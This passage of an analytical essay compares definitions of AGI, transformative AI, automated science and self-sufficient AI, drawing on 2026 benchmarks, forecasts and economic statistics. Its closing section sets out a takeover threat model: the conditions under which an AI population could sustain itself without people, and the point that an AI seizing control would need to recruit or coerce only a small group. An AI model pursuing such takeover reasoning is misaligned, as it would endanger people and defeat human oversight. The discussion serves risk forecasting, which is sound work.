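| *A Definition of AGI* | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | No | None stated |
| Competent AGI | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | No | None stated |
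| OpenAI's charter | Humans, unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Yes, but perhaps avoidable | None stated |
| High-level machine intelligence | Human workers | Every task | Yes | Cheaper than workers |
| Full automation of labor | Human workers | Every occupation | Yes | Cheaper than workers |
| Hassabis's AGI | The most exceptional people | Full range of cognitive abilities | No | None stated |
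| TED-AI | Top experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | No | None stated |
| Powerful AI | Nobel laureates; for computer work, the most capable people | Most relevant fields; all work through a computer | Only by remote control | Millions of fast copies |

TED-AI's human standard is the closest to that of powerful AI. It requires AI to equal the top experts, while Amodei's interface clause requires AI to exceed them. High-level machine intelligence covers many more tasks than powerful AI, because "every task" includes plumbing, surgery and looking after small children.

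The biggest difference is that powerful AI requires millions of copies, while none of the AGI definitions requires more than one. Only the two survey notions mention cost, but the requirement for millions of copies limits the cost of powerful AI indirectly. If the computers that trained a model can run a million copies of it, each copy uses at most a millionth of their capacity. A company that needed its whole cluster to run one system could have built TED-AI but not powerful AI.

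### One slow, expensive office worker

Suppose a company builds a single machine that can do everything an average office worker does at a desk, equally well. But the machine takes a week to do a day's work and costs $5,000 for every hour of human work it replaces.

The machine is a strong candidate for minimal AGI, since an average office worker can do the cognitive things that people typically do. But it might still be too slow to qualify. Most people can hold a conversation, and a machine that thinks at a fifth of human speed couldn't keep one going. Legg doesn't specify how fast the AI has to be.

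The same machine would score below 100% under *A Definition of AGI* because it would lose some of the ten points for speed, which include some for reading speed and reaction time. It might also lose points in mathematics, which includes calculus. On Google DeepMind's scale it would probably stay at "Emerging", because an average office worker is worse at accounting than the median accountant and at law than the median lawyer.

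The system equals people but doesn't outperform them, so it fails the charter's definition. The survey definitions exclude it for the same reason and also because of its cost. It falls far short of TED-AI, Hassabis's AGI and powerful AI.

A company that could hire a person for $40 an hour would have no reason to use this machine for ordinary work, because the machine costs 125 times as much. If its cost fell fourfold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate for a fixed workload, it would match the $40 wage after about three and a half years. A forecaster who dates minimal AGI to the machine's first appearance should therefore expect little effect on office jobs until years later. The definition of high-level machine intelligence already includes part of this delay, because it requires machines to be cheaper than workers.

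### A theorem prover that fails simple visual questions

A definition with a lower human standard can be harder to meet than one with a higher standard. A system that proves great theorems but sometimes can't count the objects in a picture would fail Legg's test for minimal AGI, because failing one typical task is enough to disqualify it. It would also fall short of 100% under *A Definition of AGI*, though perhaps by only a few points.

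However, the system could reach the "Competent" or even "Expert" level on Google DeepMind's scale, which covers only most cognitive tasks. It could also meet the charter's definition if most valuable work doesn't depend on the kind of vision it lacks. TED-AI is a closer call because its definition covers "virtually all" tasks, and weak vision could affect thousands of them, from reading an X-ray to checking a floor plan. The system might meet Amodei's intelligence clause but would fail his interface clause, which requires superhuman skill at everything people do through a screen.

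Systems much like this exist. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but need the same skill. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

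The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then used the six answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this consistency measure, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% on a single try but only 73.7% for consistency.

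Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. The model seems to misread the picture at the start, and longer reasoning doesn't correct the mistake.

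The exam is deliberately unfavourable to AI. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel had got it wrong at least once, so the exam collects known weak spots rather than sampling everyday tasks. Individual human raters answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the exam leaves out any question that two or more of its four raters missed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher, at 97.8%. There is no human figure to compare with the 86%, because the raters didn't answer the same questions repeatedly.

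Still, different tasks are hard for models and for people. People did worst at logical deduction, where models were almost always right, but did well at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the hardest categories for models.

Astra's remaining errors look systematic. If its 2.2% error rate were random, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. The actual figure is 92.4%, because it gets the same few questions wrong on almost every try. It fails about 11 of the 544 questions even when given four tries. Legg's search team would look for failures like these, as long as people can typically answer the questions. People probably can, but the raters saw only the original question in each family, not the variants.

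ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, shows how quickly such a weakness can shrink. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but it scored poorly on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the testing software. One setting let the model keep its reasoning from earlier moves, and the other compressed its history when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but Sol completed all six levels with both settings enabled.

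The set-up also explains the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard set-up lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and that run cost $26,000. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% with an adapter made for OpenAI's models. In November 2026, Mowshowitz quoted an ARC Prize figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard set-up and reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

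The higher scores seem a fairer measure of ability, since a person who forgot their train of thought after every move would play badly too. On that measure, AI no longer has a weakness here, as ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels. But a model that plays well with an adapter that preserves its reasoning during a game may still be unable to learn a job over several months, which requires the kind of memory that GPT-5 lacked.

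A high score doesn't prove generality either. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in that year's ARC Prize competition with 72.56%. All the winning systems can run offline. If a system built for the contest can score about as well as a leading general model in the standard set-up, a system can succeed at these games without being able to do much else.

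### Whether AGI already exists

The dispute between Dean Ball and Ajeya Cotra over whether Claude Opus 4.5 was AGI depended on the word "most" in OpenAI's charter. Cotra's vending-machine counterexample is weak on its own, because a system can fail at running a vending machine and still outperform people at most valuable work.

Cotra gives a better argument in a footnote to the Planned Obsolescence post. AI agents still lag behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, and Cotra thinks this is why they do worse on long, open-ended projects even when they beat experts at one-off tasks. Most jobs require learning as you go. If Cotra is right, the vending machine is one example of a weakness that affects a large share of valuable work, and Opus 4.5 did not meet the definition. Ball could reply that employers can divide many jobs into one-off tasks. Cotra doesn't find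 this the most interesting disagreement, and tries to avoid the term AGI because it is so easy to water down.

The dispute returned in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI, but its president, Greg Brockman, personally thought "we're there", as Horne (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Formally declaring AGI would once have had legal consequences under a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman told reporters that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

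Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but denied that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended, real-world work. Tests of paid work would give the best evidence of whether a model meets the charter's definition. OpenAI has such a test, GDPval, which uses tasks from a range of professional occupations. But the company reported no result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

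Later results favour Marcus and Cotra for now. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model that Brockman praised, was one of the six models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. This is hard to reconcile with a claim that AI already outperforms people at most valuable work, but it doesn't settle the question, because one research organisation's work is a small and unusual sample of the economy.

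Under the other definitions, the answer depends mainly on how wide a range of tasks an AI has to cover. The best models have clearly passed "Emerging" and have a reasonable case for "Competent", because they match or beat skilled people at programming and far surpass them in mathematics. They do not meet Legg's standard for minimal AGI if people can typically answer even one of the questions that Astra keeps getting wrong. High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor are much further away, since machines would also have to do every physical job better and more cheaply than people.

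## Transformative AI: a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, whereas AGI is defined by comparing a machine with people. A system that lacks many human abilities could therefore be transformative, while one that matches people at everything could fall short if nobody used it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), set out the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The organisation planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. Karnofsky wanted a category for the developments with the largest effects that didn't require settling whether a machine could be conscious.

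### Karnofsky's two definitions

Under the first definition, AI is transformative if it "precipitates" a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, regardless of how the AI works, how many tasks it can do or how quickly the change unfolds.

Karnofsky conceded that this definition leaves a lot to judgment, and added a more detailed one that AI meets if it satisfies any one of three conditions.

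One condition is that AI systems can, without human help, do everything human scientists would need to do to develop some other technology, and that people eventually regard that technology as the main driver of a transition on the required scale. Human scientists may still take part, and Karnofsky thought that people and AI together might make faster progress than AI alone. This condition later grew into PASTA, Karnofsky's name for automated science.

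Another condition is that AI systems can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or earned more than half of the world's wages. The fixed year matters because new occupations appear as machines take over old ones. Most people in 1800 worked in farming, and in rich countries machines now do most of that work, so those machines would meet the condition if it were based on the jobs of 1800 instead of 2016.

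The choice between counting jobs and counting wages also matters. A count of jobs gives equal weight to a farm labourer in India and a banker in New York, while a count of wages gives the banker far more. An AI that can only work through a computer is therefore more likely to meet the condition on wages than the one on jobs.

The remaining condition is met if AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the most significant driver of the transition. The AI involved might be unable to do research or hold a job. For example, governments that could monitor everything their citizens wrote and said might become impossible to overthrow. That could change civilisation as deeply as the factory did, without new science or much economic growth.

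Karnofsky points out that neither definition strictly implies the other. Suppose AI helps human physicists develop very cheap fusion power, which transforms the economy. The AI meets the first definition because it precipitated the transition. But it fails all three conditions of the second, because it couldn't have done the research alone, it can't do most jobs, and fusion was the main driver. Conversely, an AI that could do most of the jobs of 2016 would meet the second definition even if every government banned it and nothing changed.

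Karnofsky thought the second case was unlikely and expected AI that met the detailed definition to meet the first definition too. Whether capable AI would transform the world is a separate and disputed question.

Amodei and two other AI researchers, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were the technical advisers with whom Karnofsky talked most about how soon transformative AI might arrive. All three were friends of Karnofsky's and early in their careers, and he warned that they were not a representative sample. They and three other researchers worked on a list of the main unsolved problems in AI. Their combined views pointed to a probability of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, which was also Karnofsky's own estimate. Amodei's help with the forecast doesn't show that he endorsed the definition of transformative AI. Eight years later, he defined powerful AI without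 reference to its effects.

### How large a change

Luke Muehlhauser, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, said that most people who came across the first definition misunderstood it. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019), he suggested that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was partly to blame, because people who use that phrase usually mean a much smaller change.

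To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use, the capacity to make war and political freedom. These changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. They also changed much more than they did after what some writers call the second and third industrial revolutions, which brought electricity and computers. An AI that changed working life as much as the computer did would therefore fall well short of transformative AI.

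The charts give only a rough idea of the scale. Muehlhauser describes the longer study behind them, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, as personal guesses and opinions, and any estimate of average income two thousand years ago is very uncertain. But the break in the trend is so large that moderate errors wouldn't hide it.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found the term "transformative AI" too broad and split it into three levels. All three involve "practically irreversible change", which no motivated group could undo, whatever its knowledge and resources. Electricity is an example, because getting rid of it now would probably kill a catastrophic number of people.

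"Narrowly transformative AI" could change one area of life irreversibly, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative AI" could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and one sign of it would be a rise in productivity across the economy. "Radically transformative AI" could change most important aspects of life so much that it alters the long-run measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, or reverses trends that people had thought irreversible.

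Only the radical level corresponds to Karnofsky's first definition. A forecaster who follows Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone could predict "transformative AI by 2030" and mean a change like the one electricity brought, but a reader who follows Karnofsky would expect a much bigger change. Radically transformative AI by definition also meets the standard for the middle level, so a forecaster's median date for the middle level can't be later than their date for the radical one.

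### Economic growth as the test

A growth rate is easier to check than a comparison with history. One definition in METR's survey sets the threshold at world economic growth of 10%. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy reasoned that the Industrial Revolution had made the world economy grow roughly ten times faster, so another change of that size would raise growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. In 2021 her colleague Tom Davidson used 30% a year as the threshold for "explosive growth".

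The table compares these rates with 3%, which is close to recent world growth.

| Growth per year | Time for the economy to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times as large |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.6 times as large |
| 20% | 4 years | 6.2 times as large |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times as large |

The choice of threshold can shift a forecast by years. If the growth rate started at 3% and doubled every three years, it would reach 10% after about five years and 30% after about ten.

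A growth test can also be met for reasons unrelated to AI. The American economy grew at an annual rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020 because businesses were reopening after the first pandemic lockdowns. A sensible test would therefore need to measure global growth over at least a year and exclude recoveries, and somebody would still have to judge whether AI was the cause.

A transition can be enormous without producing fast growth. The agricultural revolution turned hunter-gatherers into settled civilisations, but it took thousands of years, and the economy never grew by close to 10% a year. Permanent surveillance could also leave growth unchanged, and a catastrophe caused by AI would reduce it. Karnofsky's first definition covers all these cases because it doesn't require the transition to be fast, profitable or good. A growth threshold is best seen as a test for one kind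 of transformation, in which AI makes the world much richer quickly.

### When did the steam engine arrive?

People can agree that a technology transformed the world but disagree about when. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. James Watt's much more efficient engine entered commercial use in 1776. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce a chronology in which large-scale use of coal replaced water power between 1770 and 1800, and steam spread through textiles and railways between 1825 and 1850. Muehlhauser suggests in a footnote that the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been "essentially guaranteed by 1810", although most of that impact came later.

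| Meaning of "arrived" | Steam engine | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | 1712 or 1776 | A company first builds the system |
| Deployment | 1770–1800 | Many organisations use it |
| Lock-in | Perhaps by 1810 | Nobody can practically prevent the transition |
| Visible change | 1825–1850 and later | Living standards or the balance of power clearly change |

The dates for steam power span 138 years, from 1712 to 1850. Even counting from Watt's engine, steam took about half a century to spread through textiles and railways. A forecaster in 1700 who predicted "transformative steam power by 1780" would have been right that the technology would exist by then, but wrong to expect visible change so soon.

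Of the four, creation is the easiest to assign a date to, but the date depends on which version counts. Newcomen's engine used so much coal that it made economic sense mainly at coal mines. It could perhaps have transformed the economy eventually, but Watt's engine could transform it much sooner. Stein-Perlman's example of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 raises the same question.

Transformative AI may not be a single technology with one arrival date. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that historians disagree about how much of the Industrial Revolution to credit to steam, and that changes on that scale seem to come from clusters of technologies. AI could produce such a cluster by itself, since it includes language processing, computer vision and robot learning. In that case, no one model would be "the" transformative AI, and a range of years would describe its arrival better than a single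 date.

Lock-in is probably the most important date for anyone who wants to influence the outcome, because afterwards it is too late to prevent the transition. It is also the hardest to observe, so a forecasting platform can't settle bets on it. Muehlhauser's 1810 is a guess made two centuries later, and nobody alive in 1810 could have confirmed it. Lock-in could also come before creation. If several countries were racing to build a system and none could risk stopping, the transition might be practically certain before any of them had finished.

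The detailed 2016 definition does not remove the problem. Its condition on jobs concerns only ability and cost, so AI would meet it as soon as a capable system existed at a low enough price. Its condition on science depends on which technology people "ultimately" credit with the transition. That judgment might take decades, so an AI could meet the condition in 2030 without anyone being able to show it until 2060.

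These differences affect how to read published forecasts. Muehlhauser repeated Open Philanthropy's estimate of at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would be developed by 2036, but explained that its impact might only be locked in by then, and that most of it could come later. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of development by 2036 at exactly 10%, and the chance that visible change would follow within 15 years of development at 90%. These figures imply only that the chance of visible change by 2051 is at least 9% (0.9 × 0.1). Someone who reads the original estimate as a forecast of visible change by 2036 has dated that change 15 years too early.

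The gap could be much shorter for AI than for steam. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect that AI could spread faster than earlier, similarly broad technologies because it runs on computers and networks that people already use. To use steam power, a mill owner in 1800 had to buy an engine and rebuild the mill around it.

### Growth and productivity in late 2026

The newest official figures come from the United States. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation in the third quarter, compared with 2.2% in the second. This means the economy would grow by 4.3% if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. It grew by about 1.1% during the quarter itself.

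A single quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and only 0.2% in the fourth. The BEA's first estimate for the latest quarter was 3.4%, nearly a percentage point lower. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports that estimates for the current quarter suggest growth is slowing to 2.9%.

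Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better indicator of automation's effects. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that it rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), compared with 2.2% in the year to the second quarter (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). In March, the Bureau calculated that growth had averaged 2.2% a year over the current business cycle (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Productivity is therefore growing at about its recent average, with no sign of an acceleration from AI.

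The third quarter alone looks stronger. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the agency's first estimate, an annual rate of 3.6%, with manufacturing at just 0.3%. That estimate came out three weeks before the BEA raised its figure for output, so the agency may raise it too. But productivity had grown at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the March figures, and growth over the following year was ordinary.

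These numbers are strong evidence that a visible economic transformation has not yet happened in the United States. The latest quarter's growth is less than half of the 10% threshold and about a seventh of the 30% one. The numbers are weaker evidence about other countries, but the United States accounts for about a quarter of the world economy. For the world to grow by 10% while America grew by 4.3%, all other countries would have to average about 12%, and their growth is nowhere near that.

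Growth can also rise before AI has automated anything. The BEA attributes the latest acceleration mainly to investment and government spending. A new data centre counts as investment during construction, whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive. Very fast growth in construction could therefore reflect investors' possibly mistaken belief that transformative AI is coming.

Important changes can be too small to see in national statistics. If AI doubled the output of workers who produce 2% of GDP over the course of four years, their jobs would change radically, but this would add only about half a percentage point to annual GDP growth, which is easy to miss when growth swings by several points. Similarly, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing directly to GDP.

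Current growth figures also cannot rule out that a transition is already locked in. By modern estimates, Britain's economy grew only about 1% a year at the end of the eighteenth century, two decades after Watt's engines came into use. An economist relying on growth figures in 1800 would have had little reason to expect the transformation that followed.

The condition on jobs is easier to judge, and today's AI doesn't meet it. The best models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, and many of the jobs of 2016 were physical work on farms, on building sites and in homes. AI also can't yet do everything scientists do without human help, since Alpöge guided much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis and models remain weak at designing research. Nobody can yet be as confident that the condition on AI-centred technology is unmet, because the technology's role in a transition might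 become clear only in hindsight.

At Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's narrow level, AI irreversibly changes a single area. They thought wider use of the AI of their own time, in surveillance or drone swarms, could already do this. Mathematics is now a good candidate too, because it is hard to see how the field could go back to working as it did before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

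## Automated science: AI that does all the work of research

One way for AI to meet Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI was to do everything human scientists would need to do to develop a world-changing technology. In 2021, his *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* made this a separate milestone: AI that can "essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific ...". He called it PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. The word "essentially" leaves room for people to keep doing a few minor tasks.

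### One system or many

PASTA can be a single system or a collection of systems that together do all the work. To explain how developers might build it, Karnofsky starts with a deliberately unrealistic picture in which one AI learns to play a game of causing scientific progress. Its moves include downloading papers, making notes and designing experiments, and a panel of people scores how much its work helps.

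He expected the process to be more piecemeal. Developers would train different AIs to write papers, criticise blueprints or design manufacturing processes, partly by showing them how people do these jobs. Some AIs would act as judges. One could check papers for original ideas and another for errors, and developers could use their verdicts to train a third to write papers that are both original and correct. Manager AIs would assign the work. These systems might come from many companies, none of which had set out to automate science. The milestone is reached when some set of them can do everything in research that once required a person.

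Karnofsky thinks AGI isn't necessary because a collection of research systems can speed up science without being able to comfort a child or sell a house. He wanted to keep the associations of AGI out of the discussion, because he thought something as narrow as PASTA would be enough to make this the most important century in history.

It's unclear how much narrower PASTA is, though. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) point out that AI research also depends on people who raise money, hire staff, rent computers and manage offices. If science can't speed up without these activities, PASTA has to cover much of the ordinary office work that AGI definitions cover. Karnofsky's own examples are all research, design and the management of other AIs, so he probably meant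 the narrower range.

### From more ideas to more researchers

Karnofsky's main reason for choosing this milestone is a feedback loop. Good ideas make it possible to run more AI researchers, for example by making chips cheaper or software more efficient, and more AI researchers have more good ideas. Computers already contribute to research, but people still have to do some of the steps, and the number of people grows slowly. Once AI can do every step, the number of researchers can grow as fast as ideas and hardware allow. Karnofsky argues that AI might only need to be as good as people at making more PASTA systems to cause explosive progress.

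Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose a group of AI researchers needs 12 months to find enough improvements to double its own number. The next doubling will take more work, because the group has used up the easiest ideas, but twice as many researchers will share that work. If it takes *f* times as much work, then:

time for the next doubling = (*f* ÷ 2) × time for the last doubling

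If *f* is 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, just under 7 months and so on. An endless series of them would take only four years, so a physical limit such as the supply of electricity would have to stop the process before then. If *f* is 3, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, so growth slows down even though research is fully automated.

Toner and colleagues found that the workshop's participants often talked past one another because they pictured this process differently. Some expected an explosion, in which each task that AI takes over speeds up the automation of the rest. In a second scenario, AI takes over more and more of the work, but capabilities still level off because improvements become too hard to find. In a third, AI automates coding and experiments but not the choice of research programmes, so the pace of progress still depends on people. In a fourth, progress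 keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that only people can make. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other.

### How much faster?

Karnofsky's definition sets no minimum for how much science has to speed up, so AI that did all the work of research at slightly above the old pace would meet it. Automation could also arrive so gradually that nobody noticed a break. Computers already do calculations, simulations and illustrations that scientists used to spend their days on, and a scientist from 1900 might say that we have automated most of science. The remaining steps, from 90% to 99% and then to 100%, could each take years while the economy grew at its usual rate.

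If people have to do 10% of the work of research and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 times faster. If people have to do 1%, the limit is 100 times, and if they do nothing, they no longer limit the speed at all. The last steps of automation could therefore speed up research far more than the earlier ones. Past automation had no such effect because scientists who no longer did sums by hand found other work to do, and the human share never came close to zero.

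The reply is incomplete because removing one limit leaves others. AI researchers might be expensive to run, and they couldn't make cells in a dish grow faster just by observing them. Karnofsky believes that some degree of automation would make science dramatically faster than it has ever been, but he accepts that this isn't self-evident and that he hasn't tightly proved it. The speed-up is therefore a prediction about PASTA, not part of its definition.

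A forecaster who wants the speed-up to count could write it into the question, for example by requiring AI to do all the research and make ten years of normal progress in one year. That milestone can't come earlier than PASTA and might come much later. Judges would also have to agree on how much progress a normal year brings.

### Whether laboratory handwork counts

Karnofsky's definition of PASTA could require robots to do the physical work of research, or it could allow an AI that directs human technicians. Taken literally, "all of the human activities" includes pipetting, feeding mice and repairing vacuum pumps. But the AI in his imaginary game writes instructions for experiments, which implies that someone else carries them out, and he wants PASTA to relieve a shortage of minds.

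AI could be able to direct physical work many years before robots can do it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, discuss an extreme case in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. The gap might be smaller for science alone, since a laboratory is a more controlled place than a mine or a building site.

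An AI that relies on technicians to run its experiments can also work no faster than they do. If it designs a thousand good experiments a day and the technicians can run only five, the other 995 have to wait. Scientists already face a mild version of this problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week but that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that AI is helping less in the laboratory itself.

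Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* gives an example of how quickly AI can now generate ideas. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and colleagues took most of a decade to explain how one group of drug-resistant bacteria passes on its resistance. When Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's research AI, it produced a ranked list of five possible explanations in two days. Somebody still has to test such explanations before any of them counts as a discovery. Google DeepMind considers this validation the biggest question that AI-generated ideas raise for policymakers and science funders.

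Researchers have since extended Co-Scientist to plan experiments, operate laboratory equipment and write papers. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, it worked fully autonomously in computer science, with people in biology, and under their direction in materials science. Making a layered material close to the intended one took 25 rounds of human feedback, and the researchers had not finished confirming its atomic structure. The researchers chose how much to involve people in each field, so these results don't measure what Co-Scientist could do alone. But they fit the view that manual work is an important obstacle, because an experiment in computer science needs little besides a computer.

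### Automating coding and AI research

AI research needs much less physical work than biology or chemistry, so forecasters often give its automation a separate date. The AI Futures Project also has a separate milestone for coding, called Automated Coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. At that point, the engineers might still be doing valuable work, and people could still be making every decision about what to research.

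Automated AI research requires AI to do all the work of improving AI, so the milestone depends on what counts as improving AI. Toner and colleagues include designing and manufacturing better chips, which would bring factories into the definition. A company that automated only its work on algorithms and training would not meet their definition.

Toner and colleagues also explain why AI that can do all AI research might not be able to do other sciences. Some participants in their workshop found it obvious that such a system would have broad abilities, while others thought it would need large amounts of new data for each field. The answer depends largely on sample efficiency, or how well a system learns a new task from limited data. A sample-efficient system might learn chemistry from textbooks and a few experiments. Even then, in many fields each experiment's result determines the design of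 the next, so the system might still have to wait for a long sequence of results unless it could use accurate simulations.

Cotra, who now works at METR, would consider AI research fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its rate of progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. She admits that this threshold is arbitrary. She also warns that for people who expect such a milestone within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median estimate of the time remaining.

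Cotra's test and PASTA share a weakness in that neither requires progress to speed up. An AI workforce that did the same amount of work as the human staff in the same time would pass Cotra's test.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra replaces the single threshold with a scale that can apply to any sector of the economy. She first asks what would happen if every person in a sector stopped working. In farming, output would fall by 100%, because ploughs and harvesters can't run a farm by themselves. If farmers instead lost their machines and had to work like medieval peasants, output would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

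Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which gives six milestones. By AI production she means the whole chain of chips, chip factories, factory equipment and power plants that AI needs.

| Level | Test | In AI research | In AI production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output without people is above zero | AI alone makes some progress, however slowly | Machines alone can keep producing and running some AI systems |
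| Parity | Losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people | AI labour matters more to progress than human labour | AI and robots matter more to production than human workers |
| Supremacy | Output would rise without people | Human researchers only get in the way | Human workers only get in the way |

Let *h* be the share of normal output that would remain without people, and *a* the share that would remain without AI. Adequacy means *h* > 0, parity means *h* > *a*, and supremacy means *h* > 1. Cotra's 25% test requires *h* > 0.75. She describes this as somewhat beyond parity, which is probably right in practice but doesn't follow from the definitions.

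If *h* is 0.15 and *a* is 0.10, a sector has reached parity even though it would lose 85% of its output without people. If *h* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.9, the sector passes the 25% test but has not reached parity. That could happen in AI research if computing power were so scarce that losing either the people or the AI made little difference. A company might then seem to have automated its research only because it had too few chips to keep its researchers busy.

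AI has supremacy in chess, where a person working with a program adds nothing and can only defer to it on every move. Supremacy in AI production would require AI to master so many physical skills that Cotra expects people would then be useless in practically any physical contest with an objective result, from mining ore to launching a spacecraft.

Cotra doubted that AI had reached even adequacy in research. She thought that if teams of AI agents had to replace all human researchers and engineers, they would probably get catastrophically stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents might write huge amounts of terrible code and still advance the field slightly over several years. No company would hand over its research to AI that could only just manage it, so AI could reach adequacy without anyone finding out.

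### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra's self-sufficient AI is a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself if every human died. This milestone is roughly equivalent to adequacy in AI production. Planned Obsolescence describes the work this would take. The AI population would need to maintain its power supply, buildings and chips. At first it could make more copies by finding more efficient software, but eventually it would need more hardware. Robots would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power plants. To continue for centuries, the AI would have to replace exhausted materials, deal with its own pollution and prepare for geomagnetic storms. That would take new science, so self-sufficient AI would also have to automate a good deal of research.

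Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it became self-sufficient would also destroy itself. But it could seize control earlier and still depend on people for some physical work, so in the *Asterisk* interview Cotra also suggests tracking how many people the world's AI systems need to keep running. She guesses that they need tens of millions today, and Lee agrees. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI would have to recruit or coerce only a small group.

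Lee doubts that self-sufficient AI is close, and his median date is at least four decades later than Cotra's. One reason is the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Another is durability, since a person can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Lee also points to Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that already seemed to work well six years before the interview. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

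Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly, and the question would then be how many exist. She thinks millions of bodies could sustain a reasonably large AI population, while Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion robots.

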